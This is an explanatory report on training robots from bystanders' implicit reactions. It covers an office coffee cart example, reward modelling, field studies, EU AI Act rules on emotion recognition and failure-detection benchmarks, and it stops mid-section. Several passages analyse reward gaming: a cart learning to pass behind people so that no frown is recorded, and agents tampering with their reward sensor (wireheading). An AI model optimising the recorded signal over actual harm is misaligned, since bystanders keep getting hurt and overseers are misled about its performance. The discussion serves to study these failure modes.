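# Bystander reactions and implicit social signals as training feedback for embodied agents

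## Implicit feedback and the learning problem it poses

Learning from implicit human feedback is a branch of machine learning in which a robot or other artificial agent improves its behaviour by using reactions that people show around it anyway, such as frowning, laughing, stepping back or moving a cup out of the way. For example, a robot cart with a camera and a microphone might carry open cups of coffee along a shared office corridor. It usually delivers them without trouble, but sometimes it stops in a doorway and blocks people, or brakes hard and splashes someone. Nobody in the corridor has the task of training it, but a well-designed system might learn from the scowl of the man it splashed, the sigh of the woman stuck behind it, and the head shake of a colleague who saw both incidents from her desk.

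### Who reacts, and whether they mean to teach

Implicit feedback is information about an agent's performance that comes from behaviour nobody meant as teaching. Explicit feedback is a rating, label, choice or demonstration that a person gives in order to teach or judge the agent. If the office fits the cart with "good job" and "bad job" buttons, every press is explicit feedback, while the scowl remains implicit. According to *Evaluation of Interactive Machine Learning Systems* (2018), the distinction comes from research on search systems, where people are pursuing their own task and may not know that the system treats their behaviour as a judgement of relevance. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) makes the same distinction for learning agents, classing feedback as implicit when it is a side effect of actions with some other purpose.

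Not everyone defines implicit feedback by intention, as this report does. In *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) treat intention and form of expression as separate dimensions. They class a grimace at a household robot that is cleaning badly as unintentional. But their implicit category also includes gestures and spoken comments, because software needs a statistical model to turn those into a number, whereas it can use the position of a slider directly. By that standard, someone who tells the cart "that was bad" gives implicit feedback. Under this report's definition the remark is explicit because it is intentional, however hard it is to process. Speech is hard to interpret under any definition. In AIhub's *Interview with Kate Candon* (2025), Candon, who studies human-robot interaction at Yale, points out that a sarcastic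 "good job" does not necessarily mean the robot did well.

Intention matters because people who are trying to teach may behave differently from people who are not, and a learning algorithm has to be built on some assumption about which behavior it receives. An unintentional reaction can also become deliberate. Once people in the office work out that scowling makes the cart slow down, some will scowl on purpose. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, list among the risks of their own method that someone who knows a system adapts to reactions can manipulate it, possibly at the expense of others nearby.

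The user is the person the agent serves or works with, in this example whoever ordered the drink from the cart. A bystander is someone who is present but did not choose to interact with the agent, like the man on his way to a meeting. A third party is anyone other than the user. Third-party disapproval is a negative reaction from a third party, whether or not the agent harmed them, so it includes both the splashed man's scowl and the head-shake from the person at the desk.

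Experiments tend to study people who are more involved with the agent than a passer-by is. Stiber, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Signal or 'Noise'*, put a coffee-making robot in a university hallway, which is about as close to the corridor example as the research gets. They analysed the people who stepped over a taped line, consented and placed an order, and they left out the audio of passers-by. Cui and colleagues paid their observers in proportion to the agent's earnings, which gave them a different reason to care from that of a bystander with a wet sleeve.

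### Reinforcement learning in brief

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from a numerical score. The state is whatever bears on the next decision: where the cart is, how full the cups are, where people stand. An action is one of the things the cart can do next, such as rolling on, slowing down or waiting. The policy is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each situation, usually a probability for each action in each state. After each step comes a reward, a single number, and training adjusts the policy so that rewards add up to as much as possible over time. The total is the return:

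r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose a delivered drink scores 4, a splash scores −5, everything else scores 0, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The cart meets a woman in a narrow stretch. If it squeezes past, it splashes her at once and delivers the drink two steps later, for a return of −5 + 0.9² × 4 = −1.76. If it waits, it delivers the drink after four steps, for a return of 0.9⁴ × 4 ≈ 2.62, so waiting is better. If a splash scored −0.5 instead, squeezing past would return 2.74, and the same learning algorithm would produce a cart that splashes people.

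So the behaviour depends on a number that somebody has to choose. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Kim, Shin and Lee, 2025) makes the usual complaint that hand-written rewards take expert knowledge and a great deal of tuning, and seldom carry over to another task. The corridor example has a more basic difficulty, because no engineer knows how many on-time coffee deliveries would justify one wet sleeve, while the person whose sleeve gets wet has some idea.

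### The formal problem

Cui and colleagues formalized this situation as a problem with eight elements, ⟨S, A, T, Rᴴ, Xᴴ, Ξ, d₀, γ⟩. Five belong to ordinary reinforcement learning: the set of states S, the set of actions A, the probabilities T of moving between states after an action, the distribution d₀ of starting states, and the discount factor γ. The other three, Rᴴ, Xᴴ, and Ξ, concern a human, H.

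Rᴴ is that person's reward function, the score they would attach to what the agent does. The agent never sees it. Xᴴ is the set of possible observations containing implicit feedback, for instance stretches of video of a face. Ξ is the observation function. For any course of events and any hidden reward function, it gives the probability of each observation:

Ξ(x | states and actions so far, Rᴴ)

If the cart has just splashed a man who hates being splashed, Ξ assigns a high probability to a scowl, whereas a laugh becomes more likely if he finds it funny. The agent's goal is to maximise its return under Rᴴ, but it never receives those rewards. This gives the task the structure of a partially observable decision problem, where an agent must act without seeing the full state of the world, with the reward function as the unseen part.

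In this set-up, observations arrive asynchronously. The cart may choose many actions in a second, while a sigh can come at any time. "State" includes everything that affects the chance of a reaction, such as whether the man is looking at his phone or running late. The person's rewards may depend on history, so the third splash in a week can count for more than the first. Cui and colleagues also assume that Rᴴ stays constant while reactions shift with the person's understanding of the task and the agent. Under this convenient assumption, an algorithm can attribute fading scowls to resignation when some people might have stopped minding. The formula includes only one human, H, but a real corridor has dozens of people who want different things. The formalism doesn't specify whose reward function the cart should serve.

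The observation function maps a person's wants to their reactions, but a learning system has to work backward from the reactions. It does this with what researchers call a reaction mapping, a model that estimates reward, error or another measure of performance from a recorded reaction. EMPATHIC, Cui and colleagues' method, learns a reaction mapping from video of faces.

### A reaction as the reward, or as evidence about it

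Once a system has a number for a frown, there are two quite different things it can do with it.

An agent can use a number decoded from a person's reaction as its reward. Kim and colleagues did this with scalp recordings of electrical brain activity from people watching a robot. A decoder estimates the probability p that a recording contains an error-related potential, a response the brain produces when a person notices a mistake. The robot's reward for that moment is 1 − p, combined with task signals such as success and collisions, so an 80% chance of a perceived error contributes 0.2. Ordinary reinforcement learning then increases the total reward.

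Alternatively, the system can use the reaction as evidence about a reward it cannot see. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, set out a general version in which each piece of feedback is an observation about the person's reward function. Bayes' rule then updates the agent's belief, meaning its probability distribution over possible reward functions:

P(reward function | reaction) ∝ P(reaction | reward function) × P(reward function)

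Their model of the middle term treats behaviour as a choice in which a person is exponentially more likely to pick an option the more reward it brings. This suits someone who presses the cart's stop button, since they could have left it alone. It suits a frown less well because people hardly choose to frown, so the probabilities for frowns have to come from data on how people react.

For example, the cart might pass close to a woman in the corridor, who frowns. With reaction as reward, a recorded frown scores −1 and no recorded frown scores 0. With reaction as evidence, the system starts with a 50% probability that she minds close passes. In this example, people who mind frown 60% of the time, and people who don't mind frown 20% of the time for other reasons, such as something on their phones or a meeting they are thinking about.

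| What the camera records | Reaction as reward | Reaction as evidence: probability that she minds |
|---|---|---|
| A frown | −1 | rises from 50% to 75% |
| Her face, without a frown | 0 | falls from 50% to 33% |
| Nothing, because the cart came from behind her | 0 | stays at 50% |

The two systems differ in the last row. A system that uses the reaction as reward scores a close pass from behind the same as a pass that bothers nobody, and higher than a close pass in full view, so training will favour passing from behind. A system that uses the reaction as evidence gets no information from an unseen face. If an earlier frown had raised the probability to 75%, it stays there, and the system still treats the close pass as probably unwelcome.

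In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) took a similar approach to reinforcement learning in general. To keep an agent from tampering with its own reward sensor, they proposed that it learn what is valuable from the reward signal instead of maximising the signal. This alone did not remove the incentive to tamper, so they also constrained the agent's actions.

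Even if the corridor robot treats reactions as evidence, it can reach the wrong conclusion when its observation function is inaccurate. Suppose the cart's software assumes that the camera always has a clear view, when it does not. The software then records every pass from behind as a face without a frown. The estimated probability that she minds starts at 75% and drops to 60% after one such pass, 43% after two and 27% after three. The cart ends up choosing the behaviour that a correct model would have ruled out.

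It is not always clear from published work which treatment a system uses, and a sophisticated reaction mapping does not show which one it is. A neural network that estimates reward from faces still produces reaction-as-reward if its live output goes straight into the return. A practical test is to keep the act the same and hide the reaction from the sensors. If the act's score goes up, the system was using the reaction itself as the reward.

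### The attraction and the difficulty

The main attraction of implicit feedback is that people do nothing extra to give it. Explicit feedback takes effort, and Akalin and Loutfi (2021) report in *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics* that human teachers give it less often as training goes on, from boredom or fatigue, and tend to reward more than they punish. Candon told AIhub about a study in which people played a version of Space Invaders alongside a small humanoid robot and could rate its help as they went. They gave few ratings because they were busy playing, and people carrying laptops to a meeting will give even fewer.

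The other attraction is that reactions continue after deployment as long as people are around, so the cart could adapt to the habits of an office its manufacturer never saw. However, Cui and colleagues expect implicit feedback to convey less in a given time than explicit teaching, and they present it as a complement. Candon began her doctorate hoping to learn from implicit feedback alone, found it too hard, and now combines implicit and explicit feedback.

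Implicit feedback is hard to learn from, partly because it is delayed. At the hallway coffee robot, Stiber and colleagues measured an average of 18.81 seconds between the first moment a person could have noticed an error and the first visible reaction, with a very wide spread. In that time, a drinks cart at walking pace would have moved about twenty metres and started doing something else. Reactions are also ambiguous. People smiled at 60% of the coffee robot's errors, but also in 62% of interactions outside the errors, and one of Candon's players looked upset because she had just lost a life in the game, which the robot had not caused. Silence is even harder to interpret, since it might mean approval, politeness or inattention. Some algorithms score it as zero, but *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) describes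 an experiment in which the meaning of a trainer's silence changed with the instructions the trainer had received, and bystanders receive none. Finally, the agent influences the reactions it learns from. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) models a person's feedback as a judgement of how much better or worse an action is than the agent's usual performance, so a cart that has splashed people for a month may get smiles on its first run without a spill and no reaction on its fiftieth. The cart's route also determines who sees it and whose faces it records, so it could learn to reduce the number of frowns it records without splashing fewer people.

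## What people show when a robot errs, and what may be recorded

A robot can learn from people's reactions only if they notice what it did and a sensor can detect how they respond. How often this happens depends heavily on who is nearby. Customers waiting for a drink react to nearly every mistake, while most people walking past a robot on a pavement never notice it.

### Customers and passers-by

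Stiber and colleagues set up a coffee robot in a hallway, using a mechanical arm beside a capsule machine. It ran for about three weeks, six hours a day, and the experimenters stayed away except to restock it. Customers ordered on a touch screen, then watched the arm load a capsule, place a cup, press the brew button and deliver the drink on a turntable. The researchers programmed four errors, such as leaving out the capsule or failing to pick up the full cup. These occurred at random, at most once per coffee, and the robot corrected them itself so that people got what they had ordered. It also made unplanned mistakes, which it did not correct.

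The 49 participants took part in 39 interactions, 26 with one person and 13 with groups of two to seven. The robot made 43 errors, and people reacted to all but one of them (97.67%). The delay before a reaction averaged 18.81 seconds, with a standard deviation of 36.56 seconds. Since a delay can't be negative, a spread that wide means that some reactions came more than a minute late, and an algorithm that attributes every reaction to whatever the robot did 18.81 seconds earlier would usually pick the wrong action. Two coders found the reactions by carefully reviewing 211 minutes of video and audio afterwards, and detecting them live with software would be harder.

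People were much more expressive in groups than alone. Every group member reacted to errors in some way, while some lone customers did not. Groups spoke 68.6 sentences per interaction and lone customers 3.07. For 95.65% of errors, groups volunteered information beyond noting that something had gone wrong, compared with 15.00% for lone customers. (The percentages fit 22 errors out of 23 and 3 out of 20.) Per minute, a group produced about fourteen times as much useful speech as a lone customer, but also about forty times as much speech that had nothing to do with the robot.

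Stiber and colleagues suggest that a robot could give more weight to a reaction that several people share. This is reasonable only up to a point, because they also observed that one group member's reaction set off the others', so when seven people laugh, their reactions are not independent judgements.

Experience with the robot also changed people's reactions. Thirteen interactions contained more than one error. In nine of those, people stepped in to help, and in six they stopped watching and looked at a phone, read the consent form or walked off. Seven people came back, and three of them reacted when an error they remembered did not happen again. One said "oh it worked this time", and another gave a thumbs up. A learning algorithm with no record of the earlier failure would overrate a routine success such as picking up a capsule.

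These people all wanted coffee, and the analysis leaves out at least eight approaches to the robot that ended without an order. *Peek into the 'White-Box'* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied people with nothing at stake. The researchers used a hidden remote control to drive a white box on wheels, labelled as a delivery robot, around a university campus. They made it stop at a puddle with leaves in it, as if it could not decide whether to go on. A pair of lenses on the box then flipped open, and anyone who bent down to look through them could read what the robot was unsure about.

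Most passers-by walked on without noticing the robot. In 15.5 hours, individuals or groups stepped in to help 29 times. Based on the foot traffic Yu and colleagues estimated at their three sites, roughly 13,000 people probably passed by, so there was about one intervention for every 450 people. On the busiest path, the rate was closer to one in 930. These figures are rough because the researchers counted only 15 minutes of traffic at each site and the robot wasn't stuck the whole time. A waving flag on the robot made little difference, and a beep drew more glances but hardly any more help.

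Helping also takes more effort than frowning, so 29 is not the number of people who reacted. Yu and colleagues interviewed 21 people who had looked at the robot and moved on. Nine had not realised it needed help, and three were in a hurry. The other nine realised it needed help but left anyway, five of them because it was somebody else's property. A robot that learns from reactions could not tell this last group from people who had seen nothing wrong.

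A harm's display probability, as used here, is the chance that it produces a reaction the agent records. Neither study measures this for the office coffee cart. The customers were watching the robot because they were waiting for drinks, and the box stuck at a puddle harmed nobody. A man with hot coffee on his sleeve will certainly notice, but the colleague at her desk, who might have shaken her head if she had looked up, is probably more like the people on the campus path.

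### What each kind of reaction reveals

Frowns follow robot mistakes. *Exploring Implicit Human Responses to Robot Mistakes* (Hayes, Moosaei and Riek, 2016) describes a study in which 11 people taught a small humanoid robot the Hokey Pokey, a children's dance, without knowing that the researchers were studying their reactions to its errors. The robot danced back what it had learned, one limb at a time. People frowned an average of 0.53 times during a wrong sequence and 0.21 times during a correct one. Head shakes averaged 0.21 and 0.01 respectively, and lowered eyebrows 0.26 and 0.06. Frowning was common even when the dance was right, and one participant frowned, sighed, shut their eyes, looked away and frowned again before telling the robot that it had got the dance correct. Three of the 11 showed hardly any reaction, even to mistakes they went on to point out. Such differences bias any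 system that learns mostly from expressive people.

Studies differ on whether people look towards a robot or away from it when it errs. Kontogiorgos, Tran and colleagues (2021), in *A Systematic Cross-Corpus Analysis of Human Reactions to Robot Conversational Failures*, compared two sets of recordings in which a hidden operator made a robot fail, for instance by ignoring people or giving wrong answers. In one set, people cooked spring rolls under the robot's instructions. In the other, they negotiated with it over a ranking, such as which works of art to rescue from a fire. In both, people looked towards the robot after a failure. The dance teachers in Hayes and colleagues' study glanced away more during mistakes (0.42 times against 0.24), and some of them stopped paying attention after the first mistake.

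People probably look at a robot to find out what went wrong and look away once they have given up on it. Gaze alone is therefore a poor sign of error, but it can help a system tell whether somebody who didn't frown had seen the cart.

Vocal reactions are somewhat more consistent. Kontogiorgos and colleagues found that people in both tasks spoke louder and used less positive language after a failure. Other changes in speech depended on the task. After a failure, the cooks said more (7.3 words per utterance instead of 4.4) and their pitch fell, while the negotiators said less (7.6 instead of 14.1) and their pitch rose. When the robot only repeated itself, reactions were much the same as when nothing had gone wrong.

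People's words can reveal far more about an error than the way they say them. Stiber and colleagues counted 135 sentences about errors, and two thirds of them did more than note that an error had occurred. One person mentioned that the arm had just hit a camera, and another remarked that the order they received was hot water. People also became more specific as the consequences of an error unfolded. When the arm dropped a capsule, one customer said "Oh no", and a little later reasoned aloud that the machine could not brew coffee without one. Of 22 errors that the robot did not correct immediately, 14 drew further reactions at later steps. This makes learning harder, because the clearest complaint may come while the robot is correctly pressing a button, three steps after the actual mistake.

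Laughter is hard to interpret without knowing what people find funny. People laughed at 35% of the coffee robot's errors and in 33% of interactions at other times. Groups who looked through the street robot's lenses often laughed when they read that a puddle had stopped it, and some called it cute. They enjoyed the robot's failure, but hardly anyone would want a delivery robot to learn to repeat it.

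Movements also vary in how well they indicate errors. Customers leaned in during 47% of errors, but also during 41% of other interactions. They froze during 14% of errors and never otherwise. They rarely walked away in either case.

Physical help was the clearest signal at the coffee robot. Customers helped during 44% of errors and never outside them, and someone who puts a cup under the spout shows both that something is wrong and which step is missing. Some helpers made things worse. The robot could not recognise their help, and they blamed it for the result, unaware that they had done the wrong thing. Help can also be deliberate teaching. Four people who assisted Yu and colleagues' robot said they wanted to improve its algorithm, so their help was explicit feedback even if it looked spontaneous.

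Even a clear reaction does not necessarily mean that the robot malfunctioned, because people react when a robot does something they did not expect. Some customers of a coffee robot thought it was making a mistake when it gripped the cup tightly or took two cups at once, though the designers had intended the second cup to keep the drink from being too hot to hold. People's expectations are much of what a cart must learn to judge how close it may pass to somebody in a corridor, but they are a less reliable guide for a robot making coffee.

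Customers filmed the robot in 44% of interactions and used their phones in 38%, often holding the phone in front of their face, which makes their reactions harder to read. Most repeat visitors stopped filming, so some of the early excitement in any new deployment comes from the robot's novelty.

### How much one reaction is worth

Bayes' rule gives a rough value for each signal. Suppose that the coffee robot errs 10% of the time. Stiber and colleagues' coders saw a shocked expression in 23% of errors and in 3% of interactions outside errors. If a customer now looks shocked, the probability of an error is

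(0.23 × 0.10) / (0.23 × 0.10 + 0.03 × 0.90) ≈ 0.46

For a smile, the figures are 60% and 62% instead of 23% and 3%, so the probability stays at about 10%, where it started. The same calculation gives these results for some other signals.

| Signal | During errors (share of 43 errors) | Outside errors (share of 39 interactions) | Probability of an error, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shocked expression | 23% | 3% | 46% |
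| Shaking head | 9% | 3% | 25% |
| Leaning in | 47% | 41% | 11% |
| Laughing | 35% | 33% | 11% |
| Smiling | 60% | 62% | 10% |
| Looking away | 23% | 56% | 4% |

These numbers are only illustrative, because one column gives percentages of errors and the other gives percentages of whole interactions. The interactions lasted 5.43 minutes on average, and a person is more likely to smile at some point in five minutes than in the few seconds after an error. The result therefore depends heavily on the time window used to count smiles. If the smiles outside errors came at random through an average session, the chance of one in any given ten seconds would be about 3%, and a smile would raise the probability of an error from 10% to about 70%. This estimate is no better, since smiles come in bursts and people kept reacting to errors for more than ten seconds.

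The small sample also makes these estimates unreliable. The 3% for shocked expressions is one interaction out of 39, and one more shocked face outside an error would lower the 46% to about a third. Grimaces appeared in 21% of errors and in none of the 39 interactions outside them, so Bayes' rule makes a grimace certain proof of an error. That certainty is unwarranted, because zero cases out of 39 are compatible with a true rate of nearly 8%, and at that rate a grimace would raise the probability of an error only to about 23%.

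A robot would normally combine several signals, but it can't multiply their effects as if they were independent. People who look shocked often talk and lean in at the same moment, so counting all three as separate evidence would make the robot overconfident.

### Smiles, and emotions in general

Other studies avoid the denominator problem by comparing similar stretches of time, and in those, smiling changed when the robot erred, but not always in the same direction. Hayes and colleagues' dance teachers smiled about twice as often when the robot got the moves wrong (0.15 times per sequence against 0.07), although the paper's discussion associates smiles with correct demonstrations. In Kontogiorgos and colleagues' recordings, software measured how strongly people contracted the muscles that raise the cheeks and pull up the corners of the mouth. Both movements became stronger after failures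 in the cooking task and weaker after failures in the negotiation.

Scoring every smile as a reward would therefore reward mistakes in the kitchen and on the dance floor, while treating smiles as a sign of error would give the wrong signal in the negotiation. Kontogiorgos and colleagues think the difference may come from the task, or from whether people realised that the failures were staged. Hayes and colleagues suggest that someone may find the first mistake funny and the third annoying. Both explanations are plausible, and a smile near the coffee robot could also be meant for a friend or something on a phone.

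Similar doubts apply to reading emotions from faces in general. The preamble to the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, lists limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability as reasons to distrust systems that do this. It adds that the way people express emotions varies across cultures and situations, and even within one person. On this point, *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* cites *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, a 2019 review by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues about the difficulty of inferring emotion from facial movements.

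The robot studies found similar versions of all three weaknesses, although they recorded errors, not feelings. Four out of five errors at the coffee robot drew no grimace, so grimacing is not a reliable response to errors. People frowned at correct dancing, so a frown is not specific to mistakes. The meaning of a smile did not generalise from cooking to negotiating.

A robot can instead learn a direct link between facial movements and its own errors, so it may not need to know what anybody feels. The link will have the same weaknesses, but an engineer can measure them, because a camera can establish whether the capsule fell on the floor. Nobody can check in the same way whether the man in the corridor was angry or only late for a meeting. This approach works less well for offences such as passing too close, which are mistakes mostly because people dislike them.

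### Permission to record

Whether a robot infers an emotion or only an error also matters legally. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety purposes. An amending regulation came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm White & Case's briefing *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The regulation delayed some duties and added new prohibitions, but the European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, still listed emotion recognition in these settings as a prohibited practice in autumn 2026.

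The ban applies to inferences from biometric data, which the Commission interprets to include faces, voices, gait, typing rhythm and recordings of brain activity, but not written text. "Workplace" covers offices, shops, museums, building sites and job interviews. The ban doesn't protect customers, even in a workplace, so a call centre may use software to detect anger in its callers but not in its staff. A robot in a shop would need a way to read shoppers' reactions without also reading the cashier's. The ban is especially restrictive for a cart that learns from facial expressions in an office corridor, because nearly everyone it meets there is at work.

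The exceptions are of little use for the cart. The European Commission limits the safety exception to protecting life and health, and excludes protecting property and general stress monitoring. Its guidelines allow an employer to detect high stress in people who work with dangerous machines, provided the employer uses the data for nothing else. A factory robot that stops when a worker looks frightened might qualify, but reusing the recordings to train the robot to behave better apparently would not.

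It is unsettled whether a system that concludes only "the robot erred" infers an emotion. In the Commission's view, concluding that a person is happy is emotion recognition, but observing that the person is smiling is not, so a broadcaster may count how often its newsreaders smile at the camera. There is a fairly good argument that a model that predicts the probability of a dropped capsule directly from facial movements is legal, because its output is about the robot and includes no emotion.

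The argument gets weaker as the system's output comes closer to what a person feels. The Commission says "emotion" should be read broadly and that developers cannot avoid the ban by calling an emotion an attitude. The Act's examples include surprise, amusement and satisfaction. A system that classifies a face as surprised and then deduces an error has therefore inferred an emotion. A reaction mapping that estimates someone's satisfaction with the robot also infers an emotion, even if its engineers call the result a reward.

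None of the Commission's examples involves a person reacting to a machine's mistake. *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, an analysis by the privacy think tank Future of Privacy Forum, finds it unclear whether the ban covers systems that infer emotions only as a secondary function. Under its interpretation, the ban also does not cover intentions, such as an employee's plan to resign, whereas the Commission's guidelines include them. For now, an engineer who wants to avoid the ban would do better to detect physical help than facial expressions. A camera can detect that someone has moved a cup without inferring how they felt, and this was also one of the most informative signals at the coffee robot.

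Outside work and education, emotion recognition is legal in principle but counts as high-risk. The detailed rules for high-risk systems will apply only from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS. Since 2 August 2026, however, operators of emotion recognition systems have had to inform the people exposed to them. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update* gives the example of a game that captures its player's expressions. McCann FitzGerald's *AI Transparency*, a law firm briefing, mentions written notices, icons and spoken announcements as possible ways to inform people. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

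Data protection law also applies. The Future of Privacy Forum describes a 2022 case, before the AI Act took effect, in which Hungary's data protection authority ordered Budapest Bank to stop analysing emotions in voice recordings.

Stiber and colleagues could get permission comparatively easily because their robot stayed in one place. They put up signs beside the taped line and on the doors to the hallway, explaining that anyone who crossed the line would be on camera. A depth camera, which stored no video itself, triggered the recording when someone stepped over the line. Customers then consented on the touch screen before ordering, and the researchers kept only recordings with a completed consent form. The method is considerate, but it collected no data on people who stayed outside the line.

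Tape on the floor can't mark where a moving cart will be recording. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that notice is due at the latest when a person first interacts with the system or is exposed to it. For someone coming round a corner, that may be the moment they enter the camera's view. A label or a light on the cart might be enough, though some people will make faces on purpose if the label says that the cart learns from facial expressions.

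Yu and colleagues handled incidental recording differently. With approval from their university's ethics committee, they filmed the street from about five metres away, sought consent only from the people they interviewed, and blurred everyone else's identifying features. Blurred footage still shows where people walk and whether they stop, but it would be of little use for training a robot on frowns because the blurring hides them.

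## Detecting a robot's failure from a person's reaction

Researchers usually train a detector to judge from a person's recorded face or voice whether a robot has failed. The detector is a statistical model that takes in video, sound or facial measurements and returns the probability of a failure. This is about the simplest reaction mapping, because it doesn't estimate how bad the failure was. Even so, published detectors mostly work well on people who supplied some of their training data and poorly on anyone else. An office cart constantly meets visitors and new colleagues, so its detector's accuracy on strangers matters most.

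### Building a detector

The recording of the person must be synchronized with the record of the robot's actions. If they drift apart by a few seconds, a scowl at a splash gets labelled as part of the quiet stretch before the splash. Vigni, Andriella and Rossi (2024), in *A Rosbag Tool to Improve Dataset Reliability*, checked a widely used set of recordings in which a humanoid robot talks to people in a public hall. In 17 of 54 recordings (31.48%), the camera stream had frozen at irregular moments, so the annotations no longer matched the frames. A spot check of three random recordings would have had nearly a one in three chance of missing the problem.

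Researchers also have to decide what counts as a failure. Cao, Parreira and colleagues (2025) labelled the same conversations in two ways for *ERR@HRI 2.0 Challenge*, the second of three competitions in human-robot interaction (HRI). They defined an error from the system's perspective as a visible departure from the robot's designed behaviour, such as talking over the user, and from the user's perspective as a moment when the user broke in to correct the robot. They counted 414 departures and 224 corrections in nearly 16 hours of conversation. Under the system definition, a cart that annoys everyone it passes makes no error if it keeps the distance its engineers chose.

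The detector can work on raw video frames or on features that other software extracts from them. The most common features are facial action units, which are numbers for how strongly particular facial muscles contract. *ERR@HRI 2024 Challenge* (Spitale, Axelsson and colleagues, 2024) gave contestants action units together with measures of voice and body movement. Features discard a lot of detail, but they also protect privacy and remove distractions, such as objects in the background, that a network working on raw frames may learn from.

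A single frame cannot show a face changing, so most detectors analyse a window of time. Cao and colleagues used three-second windows and moved them forward half a second at a time. They let contestants use longer windows but capped the length, at 12 seconds for departures from the design, because long windows delay detection. Windows can also be too short. Janssens, Verhelst and De Coster (2024), in *Predicting Errors and Failures in Human-Robot Interaction from Multi-Modal Temporal Data*, noticed that robot mistakes in the 2024 competition lasted 9.5 seconds on average, while the organisers' model used only five frames, a sixth of a second. Its alarms flickered on and off within a few frames. But giving the model 40 frames barely improved its scores, so the short window was not the main obstacle.

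Finally, the researchers set some data aside for testing. If they hold out some of each person's frames, they learn how well the detector handles new footage of people in the training data. In a subject-independent test, they hold out all the frames of some people, so nobody in the test contributed training data.

### Three ways to label the same faces

In *The Bystander Affect Detection (BAD) Dataset for Failure Detection in HRI*, Bremers, Parreira and colleagues (2023) tried three labelling methods and both kinds of test. They recruited people online and recorded them by webcam as they watched 46 short videos. Forty showed a person or machine failing, such as a drone flying into a grill, and six showed a task going well. After exclusions, the dataset had 2,452 reaction videos from 54 people. These viewers were bystanders in that they had no part in the events, although someone paid to watch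 clips is more attentive than someone walking past a cart.

The researchers then trained a small neural network, BADNet, to sort single webcam frames into "failure occurred" and "failure did not occur". They scored it by F1, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are right) with recall (the share of failures that set off an alarm):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A low value of either one drags F1 down.

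| Labelling method | Frames labelled as a reaction to failure | Frames labelled neutral | Total frames | F1, familiar people | Result on new people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | Those in which a researcher saw a reaction | Those without a visible reaction | 37,472 (12 people) | 95.31% | No better than chance |
| Failure versus control | All frames from six failure videos | All frames from six uneventful videos | 31,212 | 95.00% | 63.65% on average |
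| Failure time | 60 random frames from after the failure | 60 random frames from before it | 262,723 | 89.88% | No better than chance |

Each method mislabels some frames. Labelling by hand is slow, and it shows that a person reacted but not whether the failure caused the reaction. The failure-versus-control method labels a bored face as a reaction if the person was watching a video that contained a failure. The failure-time method needs only one timestamp per video, but it labels any reaction before the failure as neutral, and people often anticipate failures. For example, some viewers grimaced while a robot rocked back and forth before falling over.

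These differences hardly matter when the models are tested on people they were trained on. To test the models on new people, Bremers and colleagues held out one randomly chosen person and trained on the others, doing this for four different people in turn. The hand-labelled and failure-time versions did no better than chance. The failure-versus-control version averaged 63.65%, with a best result of 85.70%. If that best result came from one of the four people, the other three averaged about 56%.

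Four people is a very small sample, and even 63.65% may overstate how well the detector works. The new person watched the same 12 videos as everyone in the training data, so the network could have learned to tell the videos apart, perhaps from the light of the screen on the viewer's face. This is an inference, and Bremers and colleagues report no test of it. Holding out some videos as well as some people would show whether this happened.

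### Scores on strangers

The third competition tested detectors only on new people. *ERR@HRI 3.0 Challenge* (Parreira, Spitale and colleagues, 2026) gave contestants 1,319 BAD videos from 36 people to train on. The models then had to classify 326 videos from nine other people by whether the person was watching a failure or an uneventful control video.

Accuracy is a poor measure here because 283 of the 326 videos were reactions to failures, so a program that always answers "failure" is right 87% of the time. The organisers used macro F1 instead. It calculates F1 once with failures as the thing to find and once with controls as the thing to find, and takes the plain average. For the program that always answers "failure", this gives

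- failures: 2 × 283 / (2 × 283 + 43) ≈ 0.93
- controls: 0, because the program never finds one
- macro F1: (0.93 + 0) / 2 ≈ 0.46

The organisers' baseline, a retrained BADNet, scored 0.502. Its published scores are consistent with it labelling 4 of the 43 control videos correctly and mislabelling 24 failure videos as controls. That would make it correct on 81% of the videos, fewer than the program that doesn't use the face.

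Three teams submitted valid models, and each beat the baseline in at least one track. The organisers' paper gives neither the teams' names nor their scores, so it does not show whether any team came close to a usable detector. In another track, 29 people watched clips that stopped before the outcome and guessed whether things would end well, and models had to predict each person's guess from their face. The baseline had a 0.564 probability of correctly ranking a person who expected a bad ending against one who expected a good one, compared with 0.5 by chance.

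Models in the two earlier competitions were also tested on new people and had similar difficulty. In 2024, Spitale and colleagues used recordings of 23 employees who had talked with a robotic well-being coach at work over four weeks. On five held-out employees, the baseline's macro F1 was 0.54 for robot mistakes and 0.57 for moments when the employee looked uncomfortable. One model that Janssens and colleagues entered reached 82% accuracy on robot mistakes by almost always predicting "no mistake". Mistakes took up 17% of the test recordings, so always predicting "no mistake" would have been 83% accurate.

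Wachowiak, Tisnikar and colleagues (2024) won the 2024 competition with *A Time Series Classification Pipeline for Detecting Interaction Ruptures in HRI*. Their model relied heavily on data about who was speaking when, and posture data made it worse. This is sensible engineering, but it only partly detects failures from people's reactions. The coach's typical mistakes were interrupting people and failing to answer them. A record of who spoke when shows both directly, regardless of the employee's facial expression, but there is no such record when a cart splashes coffee.

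### Why familiar people are easier

People differ in how they react, so a detector should do better on a person whose reactions it has already seen. But part of the performance gap between familiar and new people could come from how researchers split their data.

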